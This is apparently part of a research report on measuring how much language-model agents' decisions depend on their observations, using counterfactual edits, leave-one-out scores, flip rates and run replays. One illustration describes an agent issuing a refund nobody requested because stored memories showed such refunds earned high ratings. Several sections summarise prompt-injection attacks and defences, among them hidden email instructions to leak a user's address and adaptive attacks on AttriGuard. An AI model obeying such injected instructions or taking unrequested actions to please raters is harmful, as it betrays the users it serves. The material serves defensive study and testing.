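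Backward tracing can also mislead because a cause of a cause may not itself be a cause, a problem Juel and colleagues leave open. Suppose a garbled stock reading makes the paper-ordering agent query the tool again, and the agent places the order after the second reading comes back as 12. The garbled reading caused the second query, which led to the order, so a backward trace could credit the garbled reading. But replacing it with a clean 12 and re-running the task would show no effect on whether the agent orders, because the agent would place the same order either way.

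### Equal success with different internal causes

Albantakis compared more than a dozen measures on similar brains that had evolved to follow a winding path. Symbols on the path told the agent to turn left or right. In the easiest condition, the two symbols always had the same meanings. In the second, the meanings changed at random between trials, so the agent had to work them out and remember them. The third was like the second but had four symbols. Of 150 evolved agents, 97 completed every path (50, 31 and 16 in the three conditions), and all 97 also completed two new paths.

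One of the measures was a version of A₀, the autonomy measure that credits the environment first. Albantakis calculated it from the agents' recorded activity, discounting the last four sensor readings. The result was close to 0 bits in the easiest condition and about 1 bit in the others, with little variation between agents in the same condition. The extra bit probably came from the agents' memory of what the symbols meant. They had learned this from their environment earlier in the trial, so discounting more past readings might reduce the score to zero and make the agents look less autonomous.

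Albantakis also calculated an interventional version, which puts the network into every possible state with equal weight, including states that never arise during the task. Its values varied considerably among agents in the same condition. The table shows how closely some of the measures agreed.

| First measure | Second measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A* from recorded activity | Entropy of the agent's state | 0.99 |
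| Interventional A₀, four past readings | Interventional A₀, one past reading | 0.93 |
| A₀ from recorded activity | A* from recorded activity | 0.85 |
| A* from recorded activity | Interventional A₀, one past reading | 0.78 |
| A₀ from recorded activity | Interventional A₀, four past readings | 0.70 |
| Internal share of an action's direct causes | Other autonomy measures | None found |

The first row shows a weakness of A*. These agents are deterministic, so A* almost duplicates entropy and mostly reflects how much an agent's state varies. The correlation of 0.85 may also overstate the agreement between A₀ and A*, because A₀ hardly varies within a condition and most of the correlation probably comes from differences between the tasks.

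The last row matters most for measuring dependence on observations, because the internal share is the only one of these autonomy measures specific to the agent's actions. Albantakis calculated it with Shapley values instead of by counting units. The internal share varied widely in all three conditions. Of two agents from the easiest condition, one had a high internal share but a low interventional A₀, and the other had a low internal share and a moderate interventional A₀. A measure of how far an agent determines its own next state is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of what determines its actions.

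Albantakis concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour can differ widely in autonomy. The 97 agents don't quite demonstrate this, because they completed the paths equally well but didn't all make the same moves. Two agents in the four-symbol condition had no working symbol sensors and must have found another strategy. But the conclusion follows from how the measures work. Two agents that always respond identically to the same inputs must have the same mutual information between sensors and motors in the same environment. Measures based on the full transition table can still differ, because they also depend on what happens between sensor and motor.

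### How reliance on memory changes during training

Ingel and colleagues tracked agents during training instead of comparing trained ones. Besides autonomy, they measured how far an agent had internalised its environment, using non-trivial informational closure. This is the redundant information about the agent's next state minus the synergistic information. It is high when the agent's current state already contains much of the information the environment provides about the agent's next state.

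The first task was a five-by-five grid where food appeared in the corners. The agent gained 10 points for reaching food and lost 1 for each move. The grid was small enough for the experimenters to calculate the probabilities exactly, but they still had to decide what counted as the agent's internal state. They first tried its location, which gave results that were hard to interpret, and then used the corner or corners it was heading for.

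Internalisation rose during training. Ingel and colleagues think this probably means only that the agent's destination came to match the location of the food, which is a consequence of how they defined its state. When food rarely disappeared, the best policy was always to chase it, and the information unique to the agent's own state fell to zero. They describe overall autonomy inconsistently, reporting a decrease in the grid task in the results but an upward trend for most of training in both tasks, followed by a fall, in the discussion.

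In the second task, an agent with a small neural memory had to reproduce the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1. Each time the pattern restarted, the environment hid the whole cycle with a fixed probability. The experimenters tried 11 probabilities and trained 30 agents for each. A₀ made up only a small part of the total information about the agent's next state when the pattern was hidden at most half the time, but became the dominant part when it was hidden more often.

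Redundant information also correlated more strongly with success when memory was more necessary, as a measure of useful memory should. Across training, the correlation was −0.07 when one cycle in ten was hidden, 0.33 when half were hidden and 0.92 when nine in ten were hidden.

Ingel and colleagues then tested whether agents with more unique internal information coped better with false observations. They changed each visible symbol with a probability of 20% and correlated the agents' success with their information scores from the unaltered task. The correlation ranged from −0.29 to 0.36 and was highest when 90% of cycles were hidden. But in that condition the false symbols directly affected only about 2% of steps, so even the highest correlation is weak evidence that the score predicts resistance to bad observations.

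A second test replaced the pattern with 2, 2, 2. Most agents copied the new pattern when they could see it and went back to 2, 1, 1 from memory when they couldn't. This is one of Ingel and colleagues' clearest results for measuring dependence, although they found it uninteresting because it had no clear relationship with their information measures. A single average over both situations would have hidden the switch from observation to memory.

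### A cue stored in the agent's position

An agent can also keep its memory outside its network. In the corridor experiment by Déletang and colleagues described earlier, an agent without internal memory used its position to remember a cue.

Watching the agents' positions would not have shown which one had internal memory. Halfway along the corridor, the agent with internal memory was already on the correct side in 98.4% of runs after one cue and 99.6% after the other, compared with 99.1% and 98.5% for the agent without it. Position predicted the turn almost perfectly for both agents, but only the agent without internal memory needed its position to choose the correct turn.

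The cue had a large total effect on both agents' turns, but pushing the agents to the opposite wall did distinguish them. When the experimenters set the position this way, the cue kept nearly all of its effect on the agent with internal memory and lost nearly all of its effect on the other.

A software agent might write "supplier confirmed" in a file and check it before placing an order, or it might rely on the confirmation in its context and never reread the file. The file would be the same in both cases, but an analyst can tell them apart by changing the file between steps and seeing whether the agent still places the order.

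### What carries over to large models

Exact calculation is much harder for large agents, but engineers can still test a measure on large agents with known answers. For example, they can build one ordering agent that follows the stock reading and another that ignores it, and check that the measure distinguishes them before using it on an unfamiliar agent.

The number of states is the most obvious obstacle. Twenty on/off units already have about a million states. If a language model has a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens (the words and word fragments it reads), a tool result of ten tokens has 10⁴⁰ possible values. The method of Albantakis and colleagues requires probabilities for all states, even those that normally never occur. Weighting all possible tool results equally would also make little sense, because nearly all of them would be gibberish. The analyst is therefore limited to a few plausible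 alternatives, as with CIC.

Estimation error appears even in agents much smaller than that. In the pattern task, Ingel and colleagues sorted the agent's memory into 15 values and took 600 samples at each stage of training. With six environment states, there were 1,350 possible combinations of old memory, environment and new memory, so more than half could not appear in the samples from any one stage. Small samples tend to inflate estimates of mutual information because chance coincidences look like dependence. Sorting a continuous memory into a few values can also erase differences that affect the action. Ingel and colleagues sorted the memory because they found no convenient way to estimate a partial information decomposition for continuous variables.

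*What Caused What?* describes a unit that copies its input but occasionally makes a mistake. When it copies correctly, the causal strength is 0.848 bits, compared with 1 bit for a unit that never makes mistakes. When it makes a mistake, the method finds no cause for the output in the input. Similarly, if a language model makes an unlikely tool call because of random sampling, there may be no cause for it in the model's context.

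Anyone with a model's weights can see every connection in it, but Albantakis and colleagues point out that even a complete record of the Go-playing network AlphaGo would not directly explain why it chose a particular move. Researchers can investigate further by changing a model's internal activity, for example through activation patching. Users of a closed model can't do this, but they can change its inputs, which is all the corridor test required.

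An analyst who can't re-run the agent has to rely on knowledge of similar agents. In another experiment, Déletang and colleagues watched an unknown agent enter one of two rooms and collect a red reward instead of a green one. They estimated a 99.2% probability that it would also have chosen red in the other room. This estimate relied on their assumption that the agent was either red-loving or green-loving, and on their having trained an example of each type. An auditor with a single log from an unfamiliar commercial agent usually has no similar agents to compare it with.

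## Changing one observation and scoring one decision

Anyone who can edit a language-model agent's messages can test the agent much as Déletang and colleagues tested their corridor agents. The analyst picks one decision, changes one earlier observation, and measures how much less likely the decision becomes.

The result depends heavily on how the observation is altered. In the paper-order example, deleting the stock reading can suggest that it accounts for a tenth of the decision to order, while replacing it with another reading suggests more than two fifths.

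### The basic procedure

The analyst starts with the exact context that the harness sent to the model before the decision and changes only the observation under test. The rest of the context, including the agent's earlier tool calls and reasoning, stays the same. The model then scores the recorded action once given the original context and once given the edited one.

Scoring doesn't require the model to generate anything. A language model gives each token a probability based on all the text before it, so the log-probability of a tool call a in a context c is a sum over the call's tokens:

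log P(a | c) = Σₖ log P(tokenₖ | c, token₁ … tokenₖ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, the result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The sum covers only one exact string, which can be too narrow. For example, an edit may shift probability from "order 10 reams" to "order 12 reams" without affecting whether the agent orders. In the figures below, P(order) is the total probability of all calls that place an order.

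Because the rest of the context is frozen, this procedure measures only the observation's direct effect on the decision. If the agent has already written "12 is below 20, so I will order", that sentence remains after the analyst edits the reading, and the agent may follow it. The analyst can avoid this by testing the model right after the tool result arrives, before the agent writes anything in response.

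With many commercial models, the analyst can't see the probabilities and has to call the model repeatedly with each context and count the actions. This works well for common actions, since 18 orders in 20 calls is clearly different from 1 in 20, but badly for rare ones. If the true probability of an order is 0.02, a batch of 50 calls contains no orders 36% of the time, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Differences in frequency are therefore safer than log-probabilities when the data come from sampling.

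### What each alteration tests

| Alteration | Stock example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | No stock call and no result | Does the agent need this observation to make this decision? |
| Blank | The tool returns an empty result | What does the agent do when a check yields nothing? |
| Swap | The tool returns 80 instead of 12 | Would another plausible value have led to another decision? |
| Contradict | The tool returns 12, but a delivery note reports 80 reams on the shelf | Which source does the agent follow when they conflict? |
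| Change an irrelevant detail | The tool returns 12, with its fields in a different order | Does the decision react to things that shouldn't matter? |

Blanking an observation differs from deleting it because the agent still sees an empty result, which is itself information. The agent may conclude that the tool is broken and try again, which shows how it handles errors but little about how it uses readings.

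Swapping one observed value for another keeps the context realistic, but someone has to choose the new value. Testing several values around the threshold is more informative than testing one. Suppose an agent is told to order when the reading is below 20. If it orders at 19 and stops at 20, it is following the instruction. If it stops only at 60, it uses the reading but applies a different rule.

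Changes to irrelevant details serve as a control. If reordering the fields changes as many decisions as changing a value from 12 to 80, the agent is reacting to edits in general, and changing the value shows little about how the agent uses it.

### Deletion against replacement in the stock example

Suppose the ordering agent produces these probabilities. The figures are invented for illustration.

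| Context | P(order) | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and reading of 12 | 0.90 | |
| Reading deleted | 0.60 | 0.41 nats |
| Instruction deleted | 0.02 | 3.81 nats |
| Reading swapped for 80 | 0.05 | 2.89 nats |

The leave-one-out score of an input x is the fall in the log-probability of the action when the analyst deletes x:

LOO(x) = log P(a | c) − log P(a | c without x)

The reading scores 0.41 nats and the instruction 3.81, so the reading's share of the two is about 10%. If the analyst replaces the reading with 80 instead of deleting it, the reading's score rises to 2.89 nats and its share to about 43%.

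The two scores differ because this agent orders 60% of the time even without a reading. A reading of 12 raises the probability of an order from 0.60 to 0.90, which is the 0.41 nats that deletion measures. A reading of 80 lowers it from 0.60 to 0.05, a change of 2.48 nats. The swap score is the sum of the two, 2.89 nats, so most of it reflects how strongly a high reading prevents an order. If the agent's default were to do nothing, with P(order) at 0.06 without a reading, deletion would score 2.71 nats and the two methods would nearly agree.

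Both shares describe the agent correctly. Deletion shows that it would probably have ordered without checking the shelf, and the swap shows that it would not have ordered if it had read that the shelf was full. The swap is more useful for finding out whether the agent used the reading, and deletion for finding out whether it needed a reading to place the order.

The reading's share also depends on the scale. In plain probabilities, deleting the reading lowers the action's probability by 0.30 and deleting the instruction lowers it by 0.88, so the reading's share is 25% instead of the 10% found with logarithms. The swap lowers it by 0.85, which gives a share of 49%. Logarithms give more weight to changes that make an action nearly impossible. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the alteration and the scale used.

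### Flip rates and the noise floor

One decision may not be typical, so analysts often test many and count how many change. Suppose an analyst takes 200 recorded decisions, swaps one observation before each, and calls the model once per decision. The agent chooses a different action in 70 cases, a flip rate of 35%. The analyst then calls the model again with the 200 original contexts, and 16 decisions change even though the contexts are the same. The flip rate with swaps is therefore 27 percentage points above this noise floor of 8%.

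| Test | Changed | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading swapped | 70 of 200 | 35% | 29% to 42% |
| Nothing altered | 16 of 200 | 8% | 5% to 13% |
| Excess | | 27 points | 19 to 35 points |

The last interval treats the two tests as separate samples, but both use the same 200 decisions, so a paired calculation is more accurate. If 10 decisions changed in both tests, for example, the paired interval would be 20 to 34 points.

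Both calculations assume that the decisions are independent, which is often wrong. If the decisions came from 20 runs of ten each, an agent that misread its task in one run could affect ten results. With a correlation of 0.2 between decisions in the same run, the separate-sample interval would widen to about 14 to 40 points. An analyst can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole runs and recalculating the excess each time.

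Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in the choice of words) to zero doesn't guarantee a noise floor of zero. *AttriGuard* reports occasional differences between runs even with zero temperature and fixed random seeds. It attributes them mainly to model providers, who may send identical requests to different hardware or versions. The noise floor also varies with the model and the task. In travel-booking tasks with up to 18 tool calls, Llama 3.3 70B's calls varied so much that the paper's defence sometimes flagged harmless ones as attacks, and the success rate on tasks without attacks fell by about 20%.

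Subtracting the noise floor can also hide a strong effect. For a choice between two actions, let p be the probability of ordering with the original reading and q the probability with the swapped one. If the analyst compares one sampled decision with another, the expected excess is:

(p − q)(2p − 1)

In the stock example, where the probabilities of ordering are 0.90 and 0.05, swaps change 86% of decisions and plain re-runs change 18%. The excess is 68 points, although the probability of ordering fell by 85 points. At p = 0.5 the excess is zero whatever the swap does, so an agent that orders half the time when the reading is 12 and never when it is 80 would appear to ignore the reading. Calling the model several times with each context and comparing how often it orders avoids this problem.

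The analyst must also define what counts as a changed decision. Two emails with slightly different wording may reflect the same decision, while payments to two different accounts do not. *AttriGuard* first compares tool names and then their arguments. If the names match but the arguments differ, a second language model judges whether the difference matters for the user's task. GPT-4.1 mini completed 70.6% of ordinary tasks under this rule and 64.7% when exact matches were required.

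### Finding the input behind a tool call

*CausalArmor* uses leave-one-out scores to detect prompt injection while an agent runs. When the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message, the system deletes the user's request and each tool result in turn and rescores the action. It divides each score by the action's length in tokens:

normalised LOO(x) = LOO(x) / number of tokens in the action

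If the order in the stock example were 20 tokens long, the reading would score about 0.02 nats per token and the instruction 0.19. By default, the system flags a tool result that scores higher than the user's instruction, so it would allow this order. Dividing by length doesn't change which score is higher, because both are for the same action. Dividing matters when an operator adds a safety margin that should mean roughly the same for short and long calls.

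The text that *CausalArmor* scores can include the agent's reasoning as well as the tool call, which can inflate an observation's score. If the agent wrote "the shelf holds 12 reams", deleting the shelf reading makes that sentence much less likely, even if the agent would have ordered paper anyway. A dependence measure should score the tool call separately.

Commercial models often don't provide the probabilities that the method needs, so *CausalArmor* calculates them with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. This substitution relies on earlier work that found a correlation of 0.94 between the leave-one-out scores of models that differed tenfold in size. In tests of other small models as scorers for an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, scorers with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all.

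This shows that a small model can detect when a tool result dominates an action, which is a large and obvious signal. The small model might still not give the same 10% share as the agent's own model. Gemma's probabilities describe how Gemma would respond to the context, and Gemma may have a different default when the stock reading is missing.

In *CausalArmor*, a language model rewrites each flagged tool result to remove instructions, and the agent then chooses again. In a benchmark where an attacker model reads the conversation and tampers with a shop's database, this defence reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. It also reduced the success rate on ordinary tasks from 73.6% to 71.0%.

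The system also replaces the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the flagged text. Leaving that reasoning in place raised the average attack success rate from 0.29% to 1.75%. An observation can therefore keep some of its influence through the agent's own words after a defender has cleaned the original text. A leave-one-out test that deletes only the original text can miss this influence.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, add inputs in the order in which they arrived instead of removing them one at a time. They measure how much each new piece of the run, Cᵢ, raises the log-probability of the final action:

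gain(Cᵢ) = log P(a | C₁ … Cᵢ) − log P(a | C₁ … Cᵢ₋₁)

The gains always add up to the total change, but they depend on the order of arrival. Suppose P(order) is 0.01 before the stock agent has seen either the instruction or the reading. If the instruction arrives first, its gain is 4.09 nats and the reading's is 0.41. If the reading arrives first, its gain is 0.69 nats and the instruction's is 3.81. Shapley averaging would remove this dependence, but it would require contexts that never occurred in the run.

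Once they have found an influential piece, Qian and colleagues score its sentences. They add the fall in log-probability when they remove a sentence (the "drop") to the change when they keep only that sentence (the "hold"):

score(s) = [log P(a | c) − log P(a | c without s)] + [log P(a | s) − log P(a | c)]

The hold is meant to find sentences that are sufficient for the action as well as necessary ones. The combined score can rank sentences but can't provide percentages, because it is often negative. If the stock context contained only the instruction and the reading, the instruction would score 3.40 and the reading −3.40.

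In an illustration of the method, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. The customer may be pleased and the log shows no error, so a search for failures would find nothing. The method traces the refund to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. This report treats that memory as internal state, so the refund would count as a decision that depended little on current observations.

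Besides the refund illustration, Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs by Llama 3.1 70B, seven of which they designed themselves. In one, the highest score went to an email with hidden instructions to send the user's Amazon address to a stranger. In another, an agent moved a delivery to the garage after the user reported a rainstorm. The highest-scoring step was the agent's update of its own memory to show heavy rain and high risk, even though the news had come from the user.

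Five people marked the sentences they thought had most influenced each action, and the experimenters kept those that all five had chosen. The method's top sentence was among them 93.8% of the time, compared with 81.3% for plain leave-one-out. These figures match 15 and 13 successes out of 16, so the difference may be two cases. The five people judged influence by reading the runs, so the test measures agreement with human expectations. If the model had relied on a sentence that no reader would suspect, a method that correctly identified it would have scored worse.

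### Removing only the power to instruct

*AttriGuard* alters observations more selectively, so that they can inform the agent but not steer it. The intended measure is the "control effect", a difference between two log-probabilities:

control effect(a) = log P(a | c) − log P(a | c with observations that only inform)

In practice, a language model rewrites each tool result. It turns structured data such as {"amount": 100, "to": "X"} into plain sentences and puts commands into the third person, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." An optional step also weakens claims that an action is necessary. The agent then chooses again, with its earlier actions held fixed. The original tool call "survives" if the agent proposes an equivalent one. This yes-or-no test replaces the log-probabilities, which are often unavailable for commercial models.

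The control effect can be close to zero for an observation that decides the outcome. If the result is rewritten to state that the text reports 12 reams in stock, the agent should still order. P(order) might fall from 0.90 to 0.88, a control effect of 0.02 nats, even though changing the 12 to 80 has an effect of 2.89 nats. When the supplier's page contains an instruction to order 500 boxes, rewriting it the same way might lower the probability of that order from 0.80 to 0.02, a control effect of 3.69 nats. The method therefore measures how much an observation acts as a command, so a low result isn't evidence that the agent ignored the observation.

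The rewriting has to be strong enough to remove the command without losing the facts. With GPT-4.1 mini, attacks still succeeded 12.2% of the time when the structured data was only flattened. Adding the third-person rewrite reduced this to zero, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 76.5% to 70.6%. At this setting, *AttriGuard* stopped all four types of fixed attack on all four models tested in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplace, banking, travel and chat tasks.

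Attackers who knew how the defence worked and could try 200 times per case did better, even against the strongest rewriting. They succeeded in four of 61 cases (6.6%) with Gemini 2.5 and six of 61 (9.8%) with Llama 3.3. The experimenters had also excluded tasks such as "complete the to-do list in this file". The test has no clear meaning for such tasks, because the user has asked the agent to treat an observation as an instruction.

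### Measuring the shift across all possible answers

A leave-one-out score follows a single action, so it doesn't show where the lost probability went. After a swap, the agent might decline to order, ask the user or order something else. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, instead compare the probabilities of all answers. Their persuasion score measures how far a particular context c moves the model's answer A to a question q from its average over many contexts:

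persuasion(c, q) = KL( P(A | c, q) ‖ P(A | q) )

Their susceptibility score averages persuasion over the contexts:

susceptibility(q) = Σ P(c) · persuasion(c, q)

The susceptibility score is the mutual information between context and answer for one question, so it is the same calculation as CIC in a single situation. Suppose the stock agent receives readings of 12 and 80 equally often and has to decide whether to order. The persuasion scores of the two readings are 0.41 and 0.45 nats, and the agent's susceptibility is 0.43 nats. The maximum for two equally likely readings is 0.69 nats, which occurs only when the reading completely determines the decision.

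Du and colleagues tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on 122 types of factual question. Each question followed a short statement that mentioned either the subject of the question or something else. Statements that mentioned the subject were significantly more persuasive for 95–100% of the question types in open form and 83–100% in yes-or-no form, depending on the model. In the model they studied most closely, answers about familiar subjects were harder to shift. These models are old and small by current standards, and the questions involved no tools, so the results mainly show that the scores vary in sensible ways.

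They also checked whether a higher persuasion score went with a changed answer. For 59% of the open question types, statements that led the model to adopt their answer scored significantly higher than those that left its answer unchanged. This held for only 34% of the yes-or-no question types. KL divergence measures how much the model's probabilities shift, but not which answer they shift toward, so a statement can score highly without changing the answer if it makes the model more certain of its original one.

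The targeted persuasion score, which Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, adds a direction. The analyst names a target answer and measures how much closer the context brings the model to it. In the simplest version, this is the change in the target's probability:

targeted score = P(target | context, question) − P(target | question)

In the stock example, if the target is an order, a reading of 12 scores 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and a reading of 80 scores 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55. Other versions account for the distance between answers. For a decision about quantity, they could treat a shift from 10 reams to 12 as much smaller than one from 10 to 500.

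Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B false statements and then asked it about the official languages of countries. Some statements substantially raised the probability of the false answer without making it the model's first choice, so comparing only the top answers would have shown no effect. In another experiment, contradictory information influenced the model more at the start or end of a context than in the middle, but the top answer did not show this difference either. When an agent's probabilities are available, a flip rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that an observation had no influence.

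### Alterations with a known right answer

The scores so far measure change but not whether the change was correct. An agent that doubles its order in response to a reading of 80 depends on the reading but has misunderstood it. To detect such errors, an analyst can write down the correct response to each alteration before running the test.

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, does this with a choice of six actions, including two options, a veto and a deferral. Each test changes something that should determine the action, such as a reason, a memory or a constraint. A hidden scoring key holds the correct new action. Other tests change only irrelevant cues, which should leave the action as it was. In simplified form, the score is:

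binding = P(correct action | relevant change) − P(changed action | irrelevant change)

An agent that always repeats its decision scores zero because it ignores relevant changes, while one that reacts to every change loses points on the irrelevant ones. Much of what Jia alters counts as internal state or instruction under the convention used here, but the same design works for tool results.

The main experiment used three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and one Mistral model. Jia compared each model's accuracy given the complete information with its accuracy under several controls, across 240 combinations of model, prompt format and task type.

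| Control | Average loss of accuracy | Combinations with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the structured information | 0.550 | 238 of 240 |
| Substitute the decisive information from another case | 0.895 | 240 of 240 |
| Draw actions at their usual frequencies, without seeing the case | 0.593 | 236 of 240 |
| Delete the decisive information (ordinary version) | 0.041 | 193 of 240 |
| Delete it more completely (32-billion-parameter Qwen only) | 0.961 | 60 of 60 |

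If one action is usually correct, a model can score well by choosing it often, without reading the case. The third control tested this explanation by drawing actions at their usual frequencies. These actions did much worse than the models with complete information, so the frequencies alone could not explain the models' accuracy.

The two deletions matter more for anyone who plans to use leave-one-out scores. The ordinary deletion lowered accuracy by only four points, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the models didn't need the information. The stricter deletion reduced the larger Qwen's accuracy from 0.998 to 0.037. Jia attributes the small effect of the first deletion to how it was designed. An analyst who finds a small effect should check whether the same fact appears elsewhere in the context, for example in a summary or in the agent's notes.

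A second experiment raises doubts about how much reasoning these tests require. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max always chose correctly when they saw only the decisive field. But that field contained the code for the correct action, so the models could have succeeded by copying it. In the stock example, the tool would return "ORDER" instead of 12. When Jia substituted the field from another case, GPT-5.4 mini followed it 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53.3%. The test shows strong dependence on the supplied text, but it can't show whether a model would draw the right conclusion from a raw fact.

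Jia also checked whether the binding score helps predict success at a more realistic task, in which six models had to find the files responsible for 300 software problems but not fix them. Predictions based on information such as the model's identity and confidence ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 87.3% of the time. Adding the binding score raised this to 93.5%.

*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) applies the same idea to cancer treatment. It uses 224 patient files of the kind that a hospital's cancer specialists discuss together. Turk wrote 12 alterations and their expected consequences before testing any model. One changes a breast tumour from positive to negative for HER2, a protein that some drugs target, so the model should stop recommending those drugs. Others add a failed treatment,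 delete test results or change whether the patient has had surgery.

A second language model compares the agent's recommendations before and after each alteration. It gives 1 for the expected change, 0.5 for a partial change or one that the agent mentions but doesn't act on, and 0 for no change. The causal sensitivity score is the average of these values. Because only changes in the expected direction count, random rewording adds less to this score than to a flip rate.

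Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI averaged between 0.309 and 0.473. They responded fairly well to a failed treatment, with scores of 0.582 to 0.868, but none scored above 0.172 when the patient's surgical history changed. Grok 4.20 agreed least with the specialists' recommendations but was the most responsive to altered facts. The two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.49), though with only six models this could easily be due to chance. The example still shows that a model can often recommend the usual treatment without responding to the details of the case.

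Turk's surgery results need caution because search-and-replace rules altered the files. A rule might delete an operation from one part of a file while other parts still imply it happened. A model could reasonably treat the missing entry as a clerical error, keep its recommendation and score 0. Three medical professionals checked 100 results and marked 37 altered cases as medically incoherent, including 29 of the 49 that involved surgery. The surgery scores stayed low when Turk excluded the incoherent cases.

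The scoring model and the majority of the professionals often disagreed about individual surgery cases. Their agreement was only 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their averages were nearly equal, at 0.10 and 0.09. The score is therefore better for comparing models across many cases than for judging one recommendation.

Turk also repeated 100 of the surgery tests with a tool that let the models read the files one section at a time, so the alterations reached them through tool results. Each agent worked through the altered file from the beginning, so the alteration could affect its later searches as well as its final recommendation. Five of the six models scored higher than before, by 2.5 to 20.3 percentage points, although the best still reached only 0.273. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.050, even though it consulted the surgical records about as often as the others and would have looked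 equally thorough in a log of tool calls.

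## Re-running a task after changing an observation

Changing an observation while keeping the agent's later steps fixed can hide most of that observation's influence. Suppose the paper-ordering agent reads a stock level of 12, writes "stock is low", looks up the supplier and places the order three steps after the reading. An analyst then deletes the reading, or replaces it with 80, and recomputes the probability of the order. It falls only from 0.90 to 0.88 (these figures are also invented), because "stock is low" is still in the context. If the analyst instead changes the reading to 80 and lets the agent continue from that step, the agent no longer writes that stock is low, and the probability of an order falls to 0.05.

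The first experiment measures the direct effect of the reading, R, and the second measures its total effect:

direct effect = P(order | do(R = 12), later steps frozen) − P(order | do(R = 80), later steps frozen) = 0.02
total effect = P(order | do(R = 12)) − P(order | do(R = 80)) = 0.85

The other 0.83 reached the order through the steps in between, mainly the agent's sentence. Statisticians call this part the indirect or mediated effect. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) explains that a small direct effect suggests the intermediate steps carry most of the influence.

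The indirect effect was 98% of the total (0.83 of 0.85), but this percentage can exceed 100% when the direct and indirect effects oppose each other. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes such a case, in which a retrieved document supports approving an application but also leads a later check to flag it. In a numerical example with opposing effects, the direct effect is −0.10 and the total effect is 0.30, so the indirect effect is 0.40, or 133% of the total. Mahale leaves the percentage undefined in such cases.

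Measuring the direct effect also means pairing the changed observation with frozen steps that would rarely follow it. The stock agent would hardly ever read 80 and then write that stock is low, so its behaviour in that context may be unusual. Mahale therefore reports how often the agent would have produced the frozen steps after the change.

### Documents that help only at a later step

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) measured how often single-step scores miss useful evidence in search tasks. An agent built on Qwen 2.5 7B answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. It could search up to four times per question. The researchers deleted each document the agent read, one at a time, and re-ran the task from that step.

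In one task, an agent had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. Its first search returned a passage that named Linda Lingle as the governor but didn't mention her party. A model given only this passage and the question couldn't answer, but the agent used her name in its next search and found her party. Without the passage, the agent never found out whom to search for.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues scored the deletion of each document by how it changed the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. They compared this with a static score, which measured how much the document improved a fresh reader's answer. Across 23,322 documents, the two scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. For 35.7% of the documents, deletion hurt the run even though the document hadn't helped the fresh reader. This figure fell to 27.2% when they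 replaced the static score with conventional search-relevance scores.

The 35.7% includes documents whose deletion only made the agent do an extra search, so it is not the share of documents that decided the answer. It also counts any harm above zero, so chance differences between runs could inflate it, even though Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used identical hardware.

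They attribute the gap to useful documents supplying names for later searches. Names that helped distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, versus 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. The same problem arises when agents play games against each other. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that changing a move changes the history behind every later move, so scoring that move alone may miss its consequences.

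### The replay procedure

A replay restarts a recorded run from a chosen step. To measure the total effect of an observation, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Record the run, including every message, tool result, model setting and random seed.
2. Restore the environment to its state at the chosen step, and check that the restoration worked.
3. Change one observation and let the same agent continue to the end.
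4. Repeat this k times.
5. Restore the same state k more times and let the agent continue with the original observation.
6. Compare how often the outcome occurs in the two sets.

If Y is 1 when the outcome occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated effect is:

effect = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(changed) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(unchanged)

The unaltered replays in step 5 extend the noise-floor control from the previous section to the rest of the run. They are necessary because an agent that failed once might succeed on a second try with nothing changed.

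In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used this kind of control to test whether models can repair failed runs by replacing one action. Their agents issued refunds and corrected stock records in a simulated back office for an online shop. Before each test, the software repeated every recorded action and checked that every observation matched the original byte for byte. The agent then continued five times from the replacement action and five times from its original one.

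The researchers first excluded runs with unstable outcomes. They replayed each run five times without alteration, then kept a failed run if at most one replay succeeded and a successful run if at least four did. This left 103 of 143 candidate runs. Excluding unstable runs makes an effect easier to detect, but the results then describe only runs with stable outcomes. Five replays are also too few to estimate a single run's success rate precisely. Even if all five succeed, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 57%.

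The analyst must also decide whether to change only what the agent sees or the environment as well. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) leaves the environment unchanged and gives the agent a current observation, an outdated one or none. In the stock example, the agent would read 80 reams while the shelf still held 12. If the agent checks again, it reads 12 and may place the order after all. If the analyst also changes the stock record to 80, a second check returns 80 again. Changing only the reading measures the effect of one wrong observation, while changing the record too measures the effect of having more paper.

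### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, released software in June 2026 for finding the step that caused a run to fail. It can replace an action or an observation, edit the agent's history or switch to another model. Its main operation is resampling, in which the same model makes the decision at step k again from the same context. The agent then continues to the end, and the software repeats this many times to estimate how the chance of a bad outcome has changed:

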